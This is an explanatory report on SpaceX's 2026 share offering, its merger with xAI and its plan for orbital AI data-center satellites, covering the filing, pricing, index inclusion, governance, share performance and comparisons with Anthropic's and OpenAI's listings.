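# The 2026 SpaceX share offering and its plan for a million AI data-center satellites

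## What did SpaceX file in April 2026, and why does it own an AI company?

SpaceX (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) is an American company that builds and launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Elon Musk founded it in 2002 and still runs it. In April 2026, SpaceX sent a confidential draft of the document required for an initial public offering (IPO) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. SpaceX held its IPO in June and raised more money than any company had in a previous IPO.

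Anyone who bought the shares was also investing in AI, because SpaceX had taken over xAI, Musk's AI company, in February. Musk justified the purchase with a plan to run AI computers on as many as a million solar-powered satellites.

### What SpaceX owns

In the confidential draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company divides itself into three segments.

Space, the rocket business, sells launches on Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, whose boosters land and fly again, and carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station for NASA. It also spent $3.0 billion in 2025 developing Starship, a much larger rocket that had made 11 test flights by the end of that year. SpaceX wants to reuse the whole of Starship and expects its third version to lift more than 100 metric tons.

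Connectivity is mostly Starlink, the satellite internet service. At the end of 2025 it had about 8.9 million subscribers and more than 8,900 satellites in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground). Households, airlines, shipping companies and governments pay for it.

SpaceX's AI business is xAI, founded in 2023. It makes the Grok chatbot and language model and owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. It earns money from subscriptions and advertising and spends it on chips, electricity and buildings, especially at its large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

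| Segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $7.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Only Connectivity made an operating profit, and the AI business lost more than Connectivity earned.

The split also helps explain why press reports gave different results for 2025. Reuters' *SpaceX registers to take rocket maker public in blockbuster IPO, source says* (2026) put the company's profit at about $8 billion, on revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion. Reuters' numbers fit Space and Connectivity without xAI, and the "profit" looks like adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, wear on equipment and some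 other costs. Axios' figures cover the whole company and all its costs.

### Musk changes his mind about a listing

Musk refused for more than a decade to list SpaceX on a stock exchange. In a 2013 email to employees, he argued that public companies' shares swing wildly when new technology is involved, which distracts the staff. He said SpaceX should wait until its Mars transport system was in place. Meanwhile, employees and early investors could sell their shares in private sales. The last of these before the merger valued SpaceX at about $800 billion.

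In December 2025, news outlets reported that SpaceX was preparing a share offering for 2026. The space journalist Eric Berger linked the decision to Musk's ambitions in AI, including data centers in orbit, and Musk replied on X that Berger was accurate.

### What an orbital data center is

A data center on the ground is a building full of computer chips, with a power supply and a cooling system. An orbital data center puts the chips on satellites. Solar panels provide the power, radiators cool the chips by giving off heat as infrared light, and laser or radio links carry the data. If you asked a chatbot a question, the request would go up to a satellite, the chips there would compute the answer, and the answer would come back down, through Starlink in SpaceX's plan. Running a finished AI model to answer requests is called inference, while building the model from data is called training. SpaceX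 gave inference as its example of work for the satellites.

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio use in the US, for permission to launch up to one million satellites. That is more than a hundred times as many as Starlink had at the end of 2025. The satellites would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, but Scientific American noted that the application gave few details about their size, specific orbits or cost. SpaceX's draft refers to Sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun and can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight. The company has since named the planned constellation Starmind.

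### The merger with xAI

On February 2, three days after the application, SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares. Profit (2026) carried a Reuters report that gave the terms, citing an unnamed source. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, which gave xAI's investors a fifth of the combined company. They received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, and some xAI executives could choose $75.46 a share in cash instead. Those terms value one SpaceX share at about $527.

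These valuations should be treated with some caution. SpaceX's was $200 billion higher than in its last private share sale. xAI's was closer to its previous valuation, which was $230 billion in November, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal*. But Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer had to agree that xAI was worth the price. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for the merger as a deal between "entities under common control".

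Musk had combined two of his companies before. In March 2025, xAI bought X, whose main owner was Musk, for $33 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. Tesla, Musk's car company, had also invested $2 billion in xAI.

Musk gave the reasons for the new merger in a memo on SpaceX's website. AI depends on large data centers on the ground, which Musk thinks need more power and cooling than the Earth can comfortably supply, Scientific American reported. Fortune (2026) quoted his argument that, in the long run, putting AI in space is "obviously the only way to scale". Musk also estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. If he is right, SpaceX could supply the rockets, satellite factory and communications network, and xAI could supply the models that need the computing. It is less clear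 why this required a merger, since SpaceX regularly launches satellites for paying customers and xAI could have been one of them.

Critics had a simpler explanation, that xAI needed the money. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed richer financing for AI research first among the things the merger made possible. AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026) noted that funding for AI construction was starting to show strain across the industry. *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition*, from the consultancy Forrester, was harsher. It called the satellite application and the merger "classic Musk valuation inflation", a story about cheap computing from space put together ahead of a share sale.

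The accounts support the critics' claim that xAI needed cash. xAI lost about two dollars on its operations for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and in January 2026 it announced another data center campus, in Mississippi, at a cost of more than $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX reportedly files for $75B public offering* (2026). Starlink's profits and a stock market listing would both help to pay for that. xAI may have had other ways to raise money, since investors had valued it highly only months earlier. Musk's stated reason may still be sincere, because a million satellites would also need a great deal of money. xAI's income has improved since then. By May the company had a contract to supply Anthropic, a rival AI developer, with computing power for $1.25 billion a month.

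### How a US share offering works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the SEC, normally on a Form S-1. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks.

The company can begin by submitting a draft that only the SEC sees. Congress first gave this option to smaller companies, and the SEC later extended it to all companies under its *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. SEC staff review the draft and send comments, usually asking for clearer or fuller disclosure, but the staff don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company responds with a revised draft. During the review, executives may gauge large investors' interest in private "testing-the-waters" meetings.

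The company must publish the S-1 and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, a series of formal presentations to investors during which the banks managing the sale collect orders. Once the SEC declares the registration effective, the company and its banks can complete the sale at an agreed price, and the shares start trading on an exchange. SpaceX planned to give only the minimum notice. It published on May 20, and Quartz (2026) reported that formal marketing could start 15 days later, on June 4.

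JD Supra, a legal publisher, says companies usually file confidentially so that they can prepare out of public view and, if markets turn, withdraw without the embarrassment of a failed offering. But investors get less time with the document. They also can't see the SEC's comments before they buy, because the SEC releases its letters at least 20 days after the IPO. This may matter, since research cited by the National Law Review found that SEC review often leads to economically meaningful changes in what companies disclose. The newsletter Deep Quarry reports that the SEC has since released its letters to SpaceX.

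SpaceX's first draft gave no number of shares, price or stock exchange, and it named no banks, which SEC rules now allow in a first submission, as BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* explains. The draft already gave Class B shares ten votes each, against one for each Class A share on sale, so that Musk would keep control. The second draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated May 7, added the Nasdaq exchange, the ticker symbol SPCX and five lead banks.

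### What the press reported in April

Bloomberg first reported the filing on April 1, followed by Reuters. Both cited unnamed sources, and SpaceX did not respond to their questions. Many later accounts, including Axios's, therefore give April 1 as the filing date, although the draft's cover is dated March 30.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported that SpaceX could seek a valuation above $1.75 trillion, raise as much as $75 billion and list in June. It might reserve up to 30% of the shares for small investors, which SiliconANGLE put at about three times the usual amount. Reuters reported the same valuation but said SpaceX could raise "more than $50 billion". Either amount would exceed the record set in 2019 by the oil company Saudi Aramco, which raised $25.6 billion, or about $29 billion including the extra shares its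 banks sold afterwards.

A day later, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Said to Target More Than $2 Trillion Valuation in IPO* (2026), again citing unnamed sources, reported that SpaceX and its advisers were floating a higher target of more than $2 trillion to prospective investors. That was at least 60% above the valuation implied by the merger two months earlier. By late May, after talks with investors, the target had fallen to at least $1.8 trillion. The June listing went ahead as reported, but the valuations are better evidence of what SpaceX hoped to get than of what it was worth.

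The contents of the draft also began to leak. On April 21, the day SpaceX had set aside to host stock analysts, Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that the company's list of risks described orbital computing much more cautiously than Musk had in public.

### Timeline, 2026

- January 30: SpaceX applies to the FCC to launch up to one million data-center satellites.
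- February 2: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- March 30: SpaceX submits its first confidential draft to the SEC, going by the date on the cover.
- April 1: Bloomberg and Reuters report the filing.
- May 7: SpaceX submits a second confidential draft.
- May 20: SpaceX publishes its S-1.
- June 3: SpaceX sets the size of the offering at 555,555,555 shares in SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026).
- June: SpaceX sells the shares and trading begins. The company also shows AI1, its first design for a Starmind satellite.
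- November 25: The FCC grants a licence for the satellite plan, with conditions.

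## How was the offering sold, and what have the shares done since?

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 Class A shares at a final price of $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated June 11. Trading began on June 12 on Nasdaq and its Texas exchange, and the sale closed on June 15.

At $135 each, the shares brought in $75 billion. The underwriters, the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors, had 30 days to buy another 83,333,333 at the same price. They bought all of them, which added $11.25 billion and took the total to $86.25 billion. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts "gross proceeds" slightly lower, at about $85.7 billion. This is probably a net figure labelled as gross, because SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1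 Registration Statement* (2026), the June 3 version of the prospectus, gives that amount as what the company expected to have left after fees and expenses.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) described the sale as more than double the $29.4 billion Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. That comparison understates the gap because only Aramco's figure includes the extra shares. If those shares are counted for both companies or for neither, SpaceX raised nearly three times as much.

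SpaceX had about 13.08 billion shares after the base offering, worth $1.77 trillion at the IPO price of $135 each. The February merger had valued each share at about $527, or about $105 after adjusting for the five-for-one split in May. IPO investors paid 28% more than that adjusted price.

### A price fixed in advance

SpaceX set a fixed price of $135 a share before its road show began. A company selling shares usually announces a price range, collects orders during the road show and then picks a price that fits the demand. Reuters described SpaceX's approach as take-it-or-leave-it pricing. *SpaceX reveals its share price and record valuation* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the price on June 3, and the road show opened the next day.

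SpaceX could still have raised the price above $135. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, which covered small investors in seven European countries, set a maximum of $162, 20% higher. It also said that those who bid less than $135 should not expect any shares.

Before setting the price, SpaceX sounded out large investors in private and lowered its target valuation in May. It may still have charged too little. The shares closed at $161 on their first day, and the same sale at that price would have raised another $16.6 billion. But by August the shares were worth much less than the $135 offering price, so the first day's price may be a poor guide to what investors would have paid for so many shares.

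### Who could buy

SpaceX planned to reserve 30% of the base offering, about $22.5 billion, for small investors. Americans could order through Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade, at the same price and time as the large funds. SpaceX also made public offers in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and seven other European countries.

Up to 5% of the shares went into a "directed share program" for employees and other people chosen by SpaceX's executives, possibly including business contacts, friends and family. These buyers could sell immediately, unlike existing shareholders.

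Bloomberg reported that the banks turned away orders from Hong Kong and mainland China because of concerns about export controls. Several banks and brokers also reportedly warned clients that they might get no shares if they had a history of "flipping", or selling newly listed shares within days for a profit.

Robin Wigglesworth, an editor at the Financial Times, saw the large allocation to small investors as a bad sign, arguing that companies usually do this when professionals won't pay the asking price. That may be part of the explanation, but Musk also has an unusually large following among small investors. In Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), the market strategist Cory Johnson attributed the shares' early rise partly to small investors' enthusiasm for Musk's vision.

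### What the banks earned, and what Musk asked of them

The banks charged $0.90 a share, or $500 million in all, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), which reproduces figures from the cover of the final prospectus. That is 0.67% of the base offering, and they charged nothing on the extra shares. Banks typically take 4% to 7% of an IPO, which would have been at least $3 billion here, although the percentage tends to be lower for very large offerings.

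In April, the New York Times reported that Musk had required banks to buy Grok subscriptions if they wanted a role in the sale. Some agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year and began building Grok into their computer systems. Musk also wanted the banks to advertise on X, though people at the banks described this as only a request.

If the report is right, the banks returned part of their fee to SpaceX, which would record the money as AI revenue. The amounts are small compared with the AI segment's $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, but the subscriptions would be weak evidence that businesses prefer Grok to its competitors.

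### Index funds as forced buyers

An index fund copies a published list of shares, such as the Nasdaq-100, and holds each one in proportion to its weight in the list. When the list's owner adds a company, every fund that follows the list has to buy the shares, whatever they cost.

Nasdaq used to make new companies wait at least three months to join the Nasdaq-100. On March 30, the date on SpaceX's first confidential draft, Nasdaq cut the wait to 15 trading days for very large companies. SpaceX had asked for early entry as a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange, which was also competing for the listing. The CRSP US Total Market Index, which some of Vanguard's largest funds follow, added SpaceX after five trading days, and FTSE Russell also changed its rules to allow earlier entry.

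S&P Dow Jones Indices refused to change the rules of the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index, after consulting investors in the spring. To join, a company needs 12 months of public trading and a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and the 12-month rule alone keeps it out until June 2027. S&P planned to let it into a broader, less popular index sooner.

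These rules mattered more because so few SpaceX shares were available. After the banks bought their extra shares, SpaceX's public float, the share of its stock that outsiders can trade, was about 4.9%, compared with more than 90% for Apple and Nvidia. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, called this the greatest "manufactured scarcity" ever in an IPO. He expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of the shares, or between a third and three-fifths of what SpaceX sold. The investment strategist George Pearkes thought the offering was designed to make the price shoot up and then collapse, with small investors taking the losses.

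Vanguard's Rodney Comegys replied that even huge IPOs enter broad indexes at very small weights. Most indexes count only the shares that outsiders can trade, called the float, so SpaceX made up about 0.1% of a fund covering the whole US market. Someone with $50,000 in such a fund owned about $57 of SpaceX. SpaceX's weight in the Nasdaq-100 was higher, about 1%, because Nasdaq multiplies the float of companies like SpaceX by three. Without an adjustment for float, it would have been about 5%.

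Comegys is right about the risk to an ordinary saver, at least at first, but Galloway's point was about the price. Purchases that are tiny for each fund can still be large compared with the number of shares for sale.

I'm less convinced that SpaceX kept the float small in order to push up the price.

To float 10% of the company, SpaceX would have had to sell about $177 billion of shares, twice what it raised in what was already the largest share sale ever. The timing doesn't fully fit either, because the price peaked within days of the listing and the Nasdaq-100 funds didn't have to buy until early July. Traders may have bought early because they knew the funds would have to buy, but enthusiasm for Musk could have produced the same peak.

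### Musk's control

Musk controls SpaceX through his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. When an owner sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, with one vote.

The final prospectus puts Musk's share of the votes at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks bought all their extra shares, which they did. He owns only about 42% of the company. Press estimates of his voting share ranged from 79%, in The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), to 85%. Buyers in the offering together hold about 1% of the votes.

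About a fifth of all the votes come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk can vote but hasn't earned. To earn a billion of them, he has to raise SpaceX's market value to a series of targets and establish a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on further market-value targets and on data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The largest data centers on the ground use about one gigawatt, a thousandth of a terawatt. Musk would still have more than three-quarters of the votes without these shares.

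Shareholders who object to his decisions have few options. SpaceX's bylaws require certain claims to go to arbitration instead of court. Shareholders must own 3% of SpaceX, alone or together, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and equals more than 60% of all the shares sold in the IPO.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, professors who study controlling shareholders, argued that the structure benefits Musk at the expense of public investors and distorts his incentives. The usual defence is that a founder with secure control can pursue projects that take decades. Musk had worried that a volatile share price would distract SpaceX, and he can now ignore the price without losing his job. But investors who come to doubt the satellite plan can't vote to stop it and can only sell their shares.

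### The share price and the bond sale

SpaceX shares closed their first day at $161, 19% above the offering price of $135. That valued the company at about $2.1 trillion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire. Fortune (2026) put the peak at $211, a few days later. Brown (2026) reported a spike above $225, perhaps because that figure includes prices during the day as well as at the close.

Ten days after listing, SpaceX offered $20 billion of bonds. Orders came to more than three times that amount, so it raised the offering to $25 billion. The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest, which should cost SpaceX roughly $1.5 billion a year.

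SpaceX planned to use most of the bond money to repay a bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term finance. SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus that affiliates of the five banks leading the IPO were lenders or administrators of this loan. Repaying it with bonds left the IPO money free for AI computing, rockets and satellites. Bond investors liked the deal, but it unnerved shareholders and the share price dropped.

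In mid-July the shares fell below $135, and they soon reached about $124. Days before, analysts at the banks that had sold the shares had published price targets for the next 12 to 18 months, with a median of $225. By August 4 the shares had lost about half their peak value, which put them near $105, roughly the price in the February merger. Someone who bought in the IPO had lost about a fifth of their money.

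### Results since the listing

SpaceX's revenue has grown very quickly in 2026, but so has its spending.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Net profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | 15% | −$4.3 billion | $10.1 billion |
| April–June | $7.8 billion | 92% | −$0.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| July–September | $14.6 billion | 161% | $4.4 billion | about $19.6 billion |

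SpaceX reported its second-quarter results on August 4. Revenue beat analysts' forecasts by almost $1 billion, but the shares fell 6% to 8% in after-hours trading. Fortune (2026) attributed the drop to capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Analysts had expected $13.2 billion, but SpaceX spent $18.4 billion, including nearly $16 billion on AI computing. Musk argued that the spending would bring annual revenue to $1 trillion in 2030, a year earlier than he had previously thought.

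SpaceX can afford this for a while. It had $100 billion in cash and securities that it could easily sell, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and $47.5 billion of orders still to fulfil.

SpaceX did much better in the third quarter, making a profit of $4.4 billion compared with a loss of $1.1 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) covered the results on October 20. SpaceX could still have spent more cash than it took in, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over several years. EconoTimes also reported that the shares fell another 2.2% between November 10 and 12.

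Some of the new revenue comes from renting computers to other AI companies. Johnson, the market strategist, said SpaceX has computers to spare because Grok hasn't done well against its rivals. He thought the income was welcome in the short run, but that renting was a worse business than owning a great AI model. The rentals may be good news for the satellite plan, though, because they suggest that SpaceX could find customers for computing in orbit even if few people use Grok.

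### When existing shareholders can sell

Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after an IPO when they can't sell, so that they don't flood the market with shares. Lock-ups typically end all at once after 180 days, but SpaceX released its shares in stages.

| Date | Shares released, at most |
|---|---|
| August 6, 2026, after second-quarter results | 912 million |
| August 20 to October 24, in instalments | 1.7 billion |
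| October 22, after third-quarter results | 1.3 billion |
| December 8, after the close of trading | 798 million |
| Early 2027 to the summer, in instalments | 1.8 billion |
| June 12, 2027 (Musk's shares) | 6.4 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported that investors feared the August release of shares would make trading volatile. Brown wrote that the release could more than quadruple the number of shares available to trade, but the prospectus supports a smaller increase, to about 2.4 times the number sold in the IPO.

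Shareholders could have sold a further 456 million shares that day if the price had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offering price, on at least five of the previous ten trading days. The price was far below that, so they had to wait. This is why the December release is so large, covering more shares than SpaceX sold in the whole IPO.

Carter (2026), in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*, confirmed that the 180-day lock-up ends after the close on December 8, so December 9 is the first full day the last of these shares can trade. Up to about 40% of SpaceX will then be free to trade, compared with 5% in June. Index funds will have to buy more as the float grows, which should absorb some of the selling. Robert Greifeld, a former head of Nasdaq, expected many early investors to sell without worrying much about the price, since someone who has made 20 times their money may not mind getting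 19.5 times.

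## How does the offering fit into the 2026 run of AI listings?

SpaceX held the record for the largest IPO for five months. On November 18, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion compared with SpaceX's $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's total was higher after its banks bought extra shares, but Anthropic's banks had a similar option that was large enough to take its total past SpaceX's.

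Two other AI companies also took steps to go public in 2026. Cerebras, a chipmaker, listed in May, and Fortune reported that its shares closed up almost 70%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed a draft registration in June but has postponed its IPO.

| Company | Steps towards a listing | Money and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Listed May 14 | Shares up almost 70% on the first day |
| SpaceX | Draft dated March 30, listed June 12 | $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with the extra shares, at $1.77 trillion |
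| Anthropic | Draft filed June 1, listed November 19 | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from partners, at $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | Draft announced June 8, IPO planned for the first half of 2027 | Seeking up to $20 billion privately, at $1.25 trillion |

News of SpaceX's confidential filing leaked, but Anthropic (2026) announced its own on the day it submitted the draft. Strong demand let Anthropic price its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and sell 155 million more than intended, according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the IPO price, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

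On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The close was 17% above the IPO price but 13% below the opening price.

The reasons for OpenAI's delay have changed over the year. In late June, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list because technology shares had been volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). In September, chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and pointed to the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

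By December, OpenAI was also struggling to raise money privately. It had cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report. It had raised about $11 billion by early November. OpenAI had been considering delaying its IPO for market reasons since June, though Altman may well have meant what he said about safety.

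### Why they came to market together

The cost of computing is the clearest reason for these listings. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital. SpaceX's capital spending was about $48 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic needs so much computing power that it rents some from SpaceX.

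Private investors don't seem to have run out of money, at least in the spring. OpenAI announced $122 billion of private commitments in March. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion when it submitted its draft IPO filing, according to Fiegerman (2026) in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*. Either sum is more than twice what Saudi Aramco raised in the largest IPO before SpaceX's.

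Plentiful private money may explain the size of the offerings better than their timing, because a company that can raise tens of billions privately can put off listing until it is enormous. Philip Zecher, who manages Michigan State University's investments, made this point in Institutional Investor's *Investors See the Trillion-Dollar IPO as an Outlier, Not the Norm*.

But private money seems to have limits. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy clients had shown interest in OpenAI's latest round, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. If Anthropic and SpaceX expected similar trouble raising private money, they had a good reason to list while demand was strong.

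Early investors and employees also wanted a way to sell. Private shares are hard to trade, and few young companies had listed in recent years. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, counted 48 IPOs in 2025 by US companies backed by venture capital. It considered that too few for a full recovery in venture investing, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook forecasts cautious improvement for venture-backed IPOs in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's IPO made its seven founders and many of its employees billionaires, at least on paper.

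Each company also had an incentive to go before the others. Some analysts thought investors might not want to buy into two big AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Anthropic filed its draft a week before OpenAI announced its own, and Anthropic also listed first. OpenAI has had the most trouble raising money since, which fits the idea that going first helps. But OpenAI also loses far more money than Anthropic, so investors could have preferred Anthropic regardless of the order.

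### Whether SpaceX helped or hurt the others

A successful IPO can encourage other companies to list by showing that investors will buy, but it can also leave investors with less money for those companies' shares. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* warned of a flood of new stock, since each giant offering adds shares that investors have to pay for.

SpaceX and Anthropic together raised $156 billion in 2026, not counting any extra shares. That is more than the total for any year from 1980 to 2025 in the standard records of American IPOs, which are kept by Jay Ritter, an emeritus finance professor at the University of Florida. The records leave out some types of company, such as property trusts. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) puts the highest annual total in that period at $145 billion, in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. All 90 IPOs in 2025 raised $39 billion.

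Even so, Anthropic's sale is strong evidence that SpaceX didn't use up the available money. Anthropic raised more in its initial sale than SpaceX had, at a price above its range and in a bad market. US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

It's also doubtful that SpaceX opened the market for AI companies, because investors had welcomed Cerebras a month earlier. But SpaceX did show for the first time, in June, that a $75 billion offering was possible.

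The indexes hit a seven-month low in November, which means they had fallen below their level at SpaceX's listing. The new shares may have contributed, but there were other causes. Oreskovic pointed to a change of leadership at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and to growing public opposition to data centers. To separate these effects, you would need to know what investors sold to pay for their SpaceX shares.

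SpaceX's falling share price may have hurt companies selling shares after it more than the size of its offering. Krudy reported that just before Anthropic's debut, the fund manager Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying, because shares are often cheaper long after an IPO. Investors had once expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion, but it accepted a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That shortfall made investors more cautious about OpenAI, according to the Financial Times report that Faisal relayed.

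### SpaceX and its rivals compared

Investors often compare unprofitable companies by price-to-sales ratio, a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue. By this measure, SpaceX was much more expensive than its two main rivals.

| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue | $18.7 billion in 2025 | $33.2 billion in January–September 2026 | $35 billion expected in 2026 |
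| Price-to-sales ratio | 95 | 34, if the nine-month rate lasts all year | 36 |
| Loss in the latest reported quarter | $4.3 billion (net) | $0.6 billion (operating) | $13.5 billion (operating) |

The comparison is rough. OpenAI is still private, and its loss comes from press reports. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) describes Anthropic's $1.5 trillion as a "fully diluted" value, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. SpaceX's $1.77 trillion covers only the shares that existed after the sale, so the real gap between the two is probably wider.

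Net losses would be even more misleading for Anthropic. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of this came from the accounting for its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When such notes rise in value, a company may have to record a loss even though it hasn't spent any cash.

SpaceX got a higher multiple of sales than Anthropic even though it was growing more slowly. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth. SpaceX's revenue had grown 15% in the quarter before its IPO, while Anthropic's revenue for the nine months was 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

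SpaceX has since achieved some of the growth that investors expected. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $58 billion a year, and the IPO valuation would be only 30 times sales. Buyers in June could foresee part of this increase, because SpaceX had already signed its contract with Anthropic, but they were still paying for a lot of growth that hadn't happened.

### Is this 1999 again?

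In 1999 and early 2000, investors bought shares in hundreds of young internet companies at very high prices. Many of the companies never made a profit, and the prices collapsed. Those years were extreme by the standards of Ritter's records, which run to the end of 2025.

| US technology listings | 1999 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 370 | 261 | 34 |
| Median price-to-sales ratio | 26.5 | 31.7 | 11.8 |
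| Share that were profitable | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Median annual revenue, in 2024 dollars | $23 million | $23 million | $90 million |
| Median age of company | 4 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| Number that doubled in price on the first day | 114 | 70 | 3 |

The case that 2026 resembles those years is mainly about price. SpaceX sold its shares at three times the median multiple of 2000, and Anthropic's multiple was slightly above that median. Neither company had been making a profit. Some of the money also returns to its source, since Nvidia and Google invest in Anthropic, which buys computing power.

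IPOs priced at high multiples of sales have tended to disappoint. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* uses Ritter's data to compare average three-year returns. Its most expensive group starts at 40 times sales, less than half SpaceX's multiple. In Carson Group's comparison, the cheapest companies, at under five times sales, lagged by only 1.3 percentage points. Carson Group expected SpaceX shares to rise very sharply on the first day, followed by "a slog over the long term".

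SpaceX gained only 19% on its first day, close to the average for all IPOs since 1980, and Anthropic gained 17%. The average in 1999 and 2000 was 65%, but according to Ritter, companies with at least $500 million of annual revenue gained an average of just 17% in those years. Since big companies had modest first-day gains even during that bubble, the modest gains of 2026 are weak evidence that there isn't a bubble now.

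The better argument against the comparison is that these companies have much larger businesses than most internet companies did in 1999. SpaceX was 24 years old when it listed, and its 2025 revenue was roughly 800 times that of the median technology company in 1999. Anthropic is only five years old but has tens of billions of dollars in sales. These companies could be badly overpriced and still survive, which many of the internet companies couldn't.

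There have also been few signs of weaker companies rushing to list. Fortune (2026) described how small, unprofitable businesses that would normally be rejected get through when every IPO is rising. But in January, PitchBook still considered the IPO market far from fully functional, and investors have since resisted some prices. They pushed SpaceX below its IPO price within about a month and wouldn't give OpenAI the valuation it wanted in September. The Fortune article also warned that during a boom, strong companies tend to list at prices that are hard to justify, which describes SpaceX better.

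So these companies are priced like those of 1999 but differ in other ways, which makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely. Investors could still lose a great deal because so much of the value is in so few companies. By Ritter's figures, the 856 companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 were together worth about $2.4 trillion in today's money at the end of their first day of trading. SpaceX and Anthropic together were worth about $3.4 trillion.

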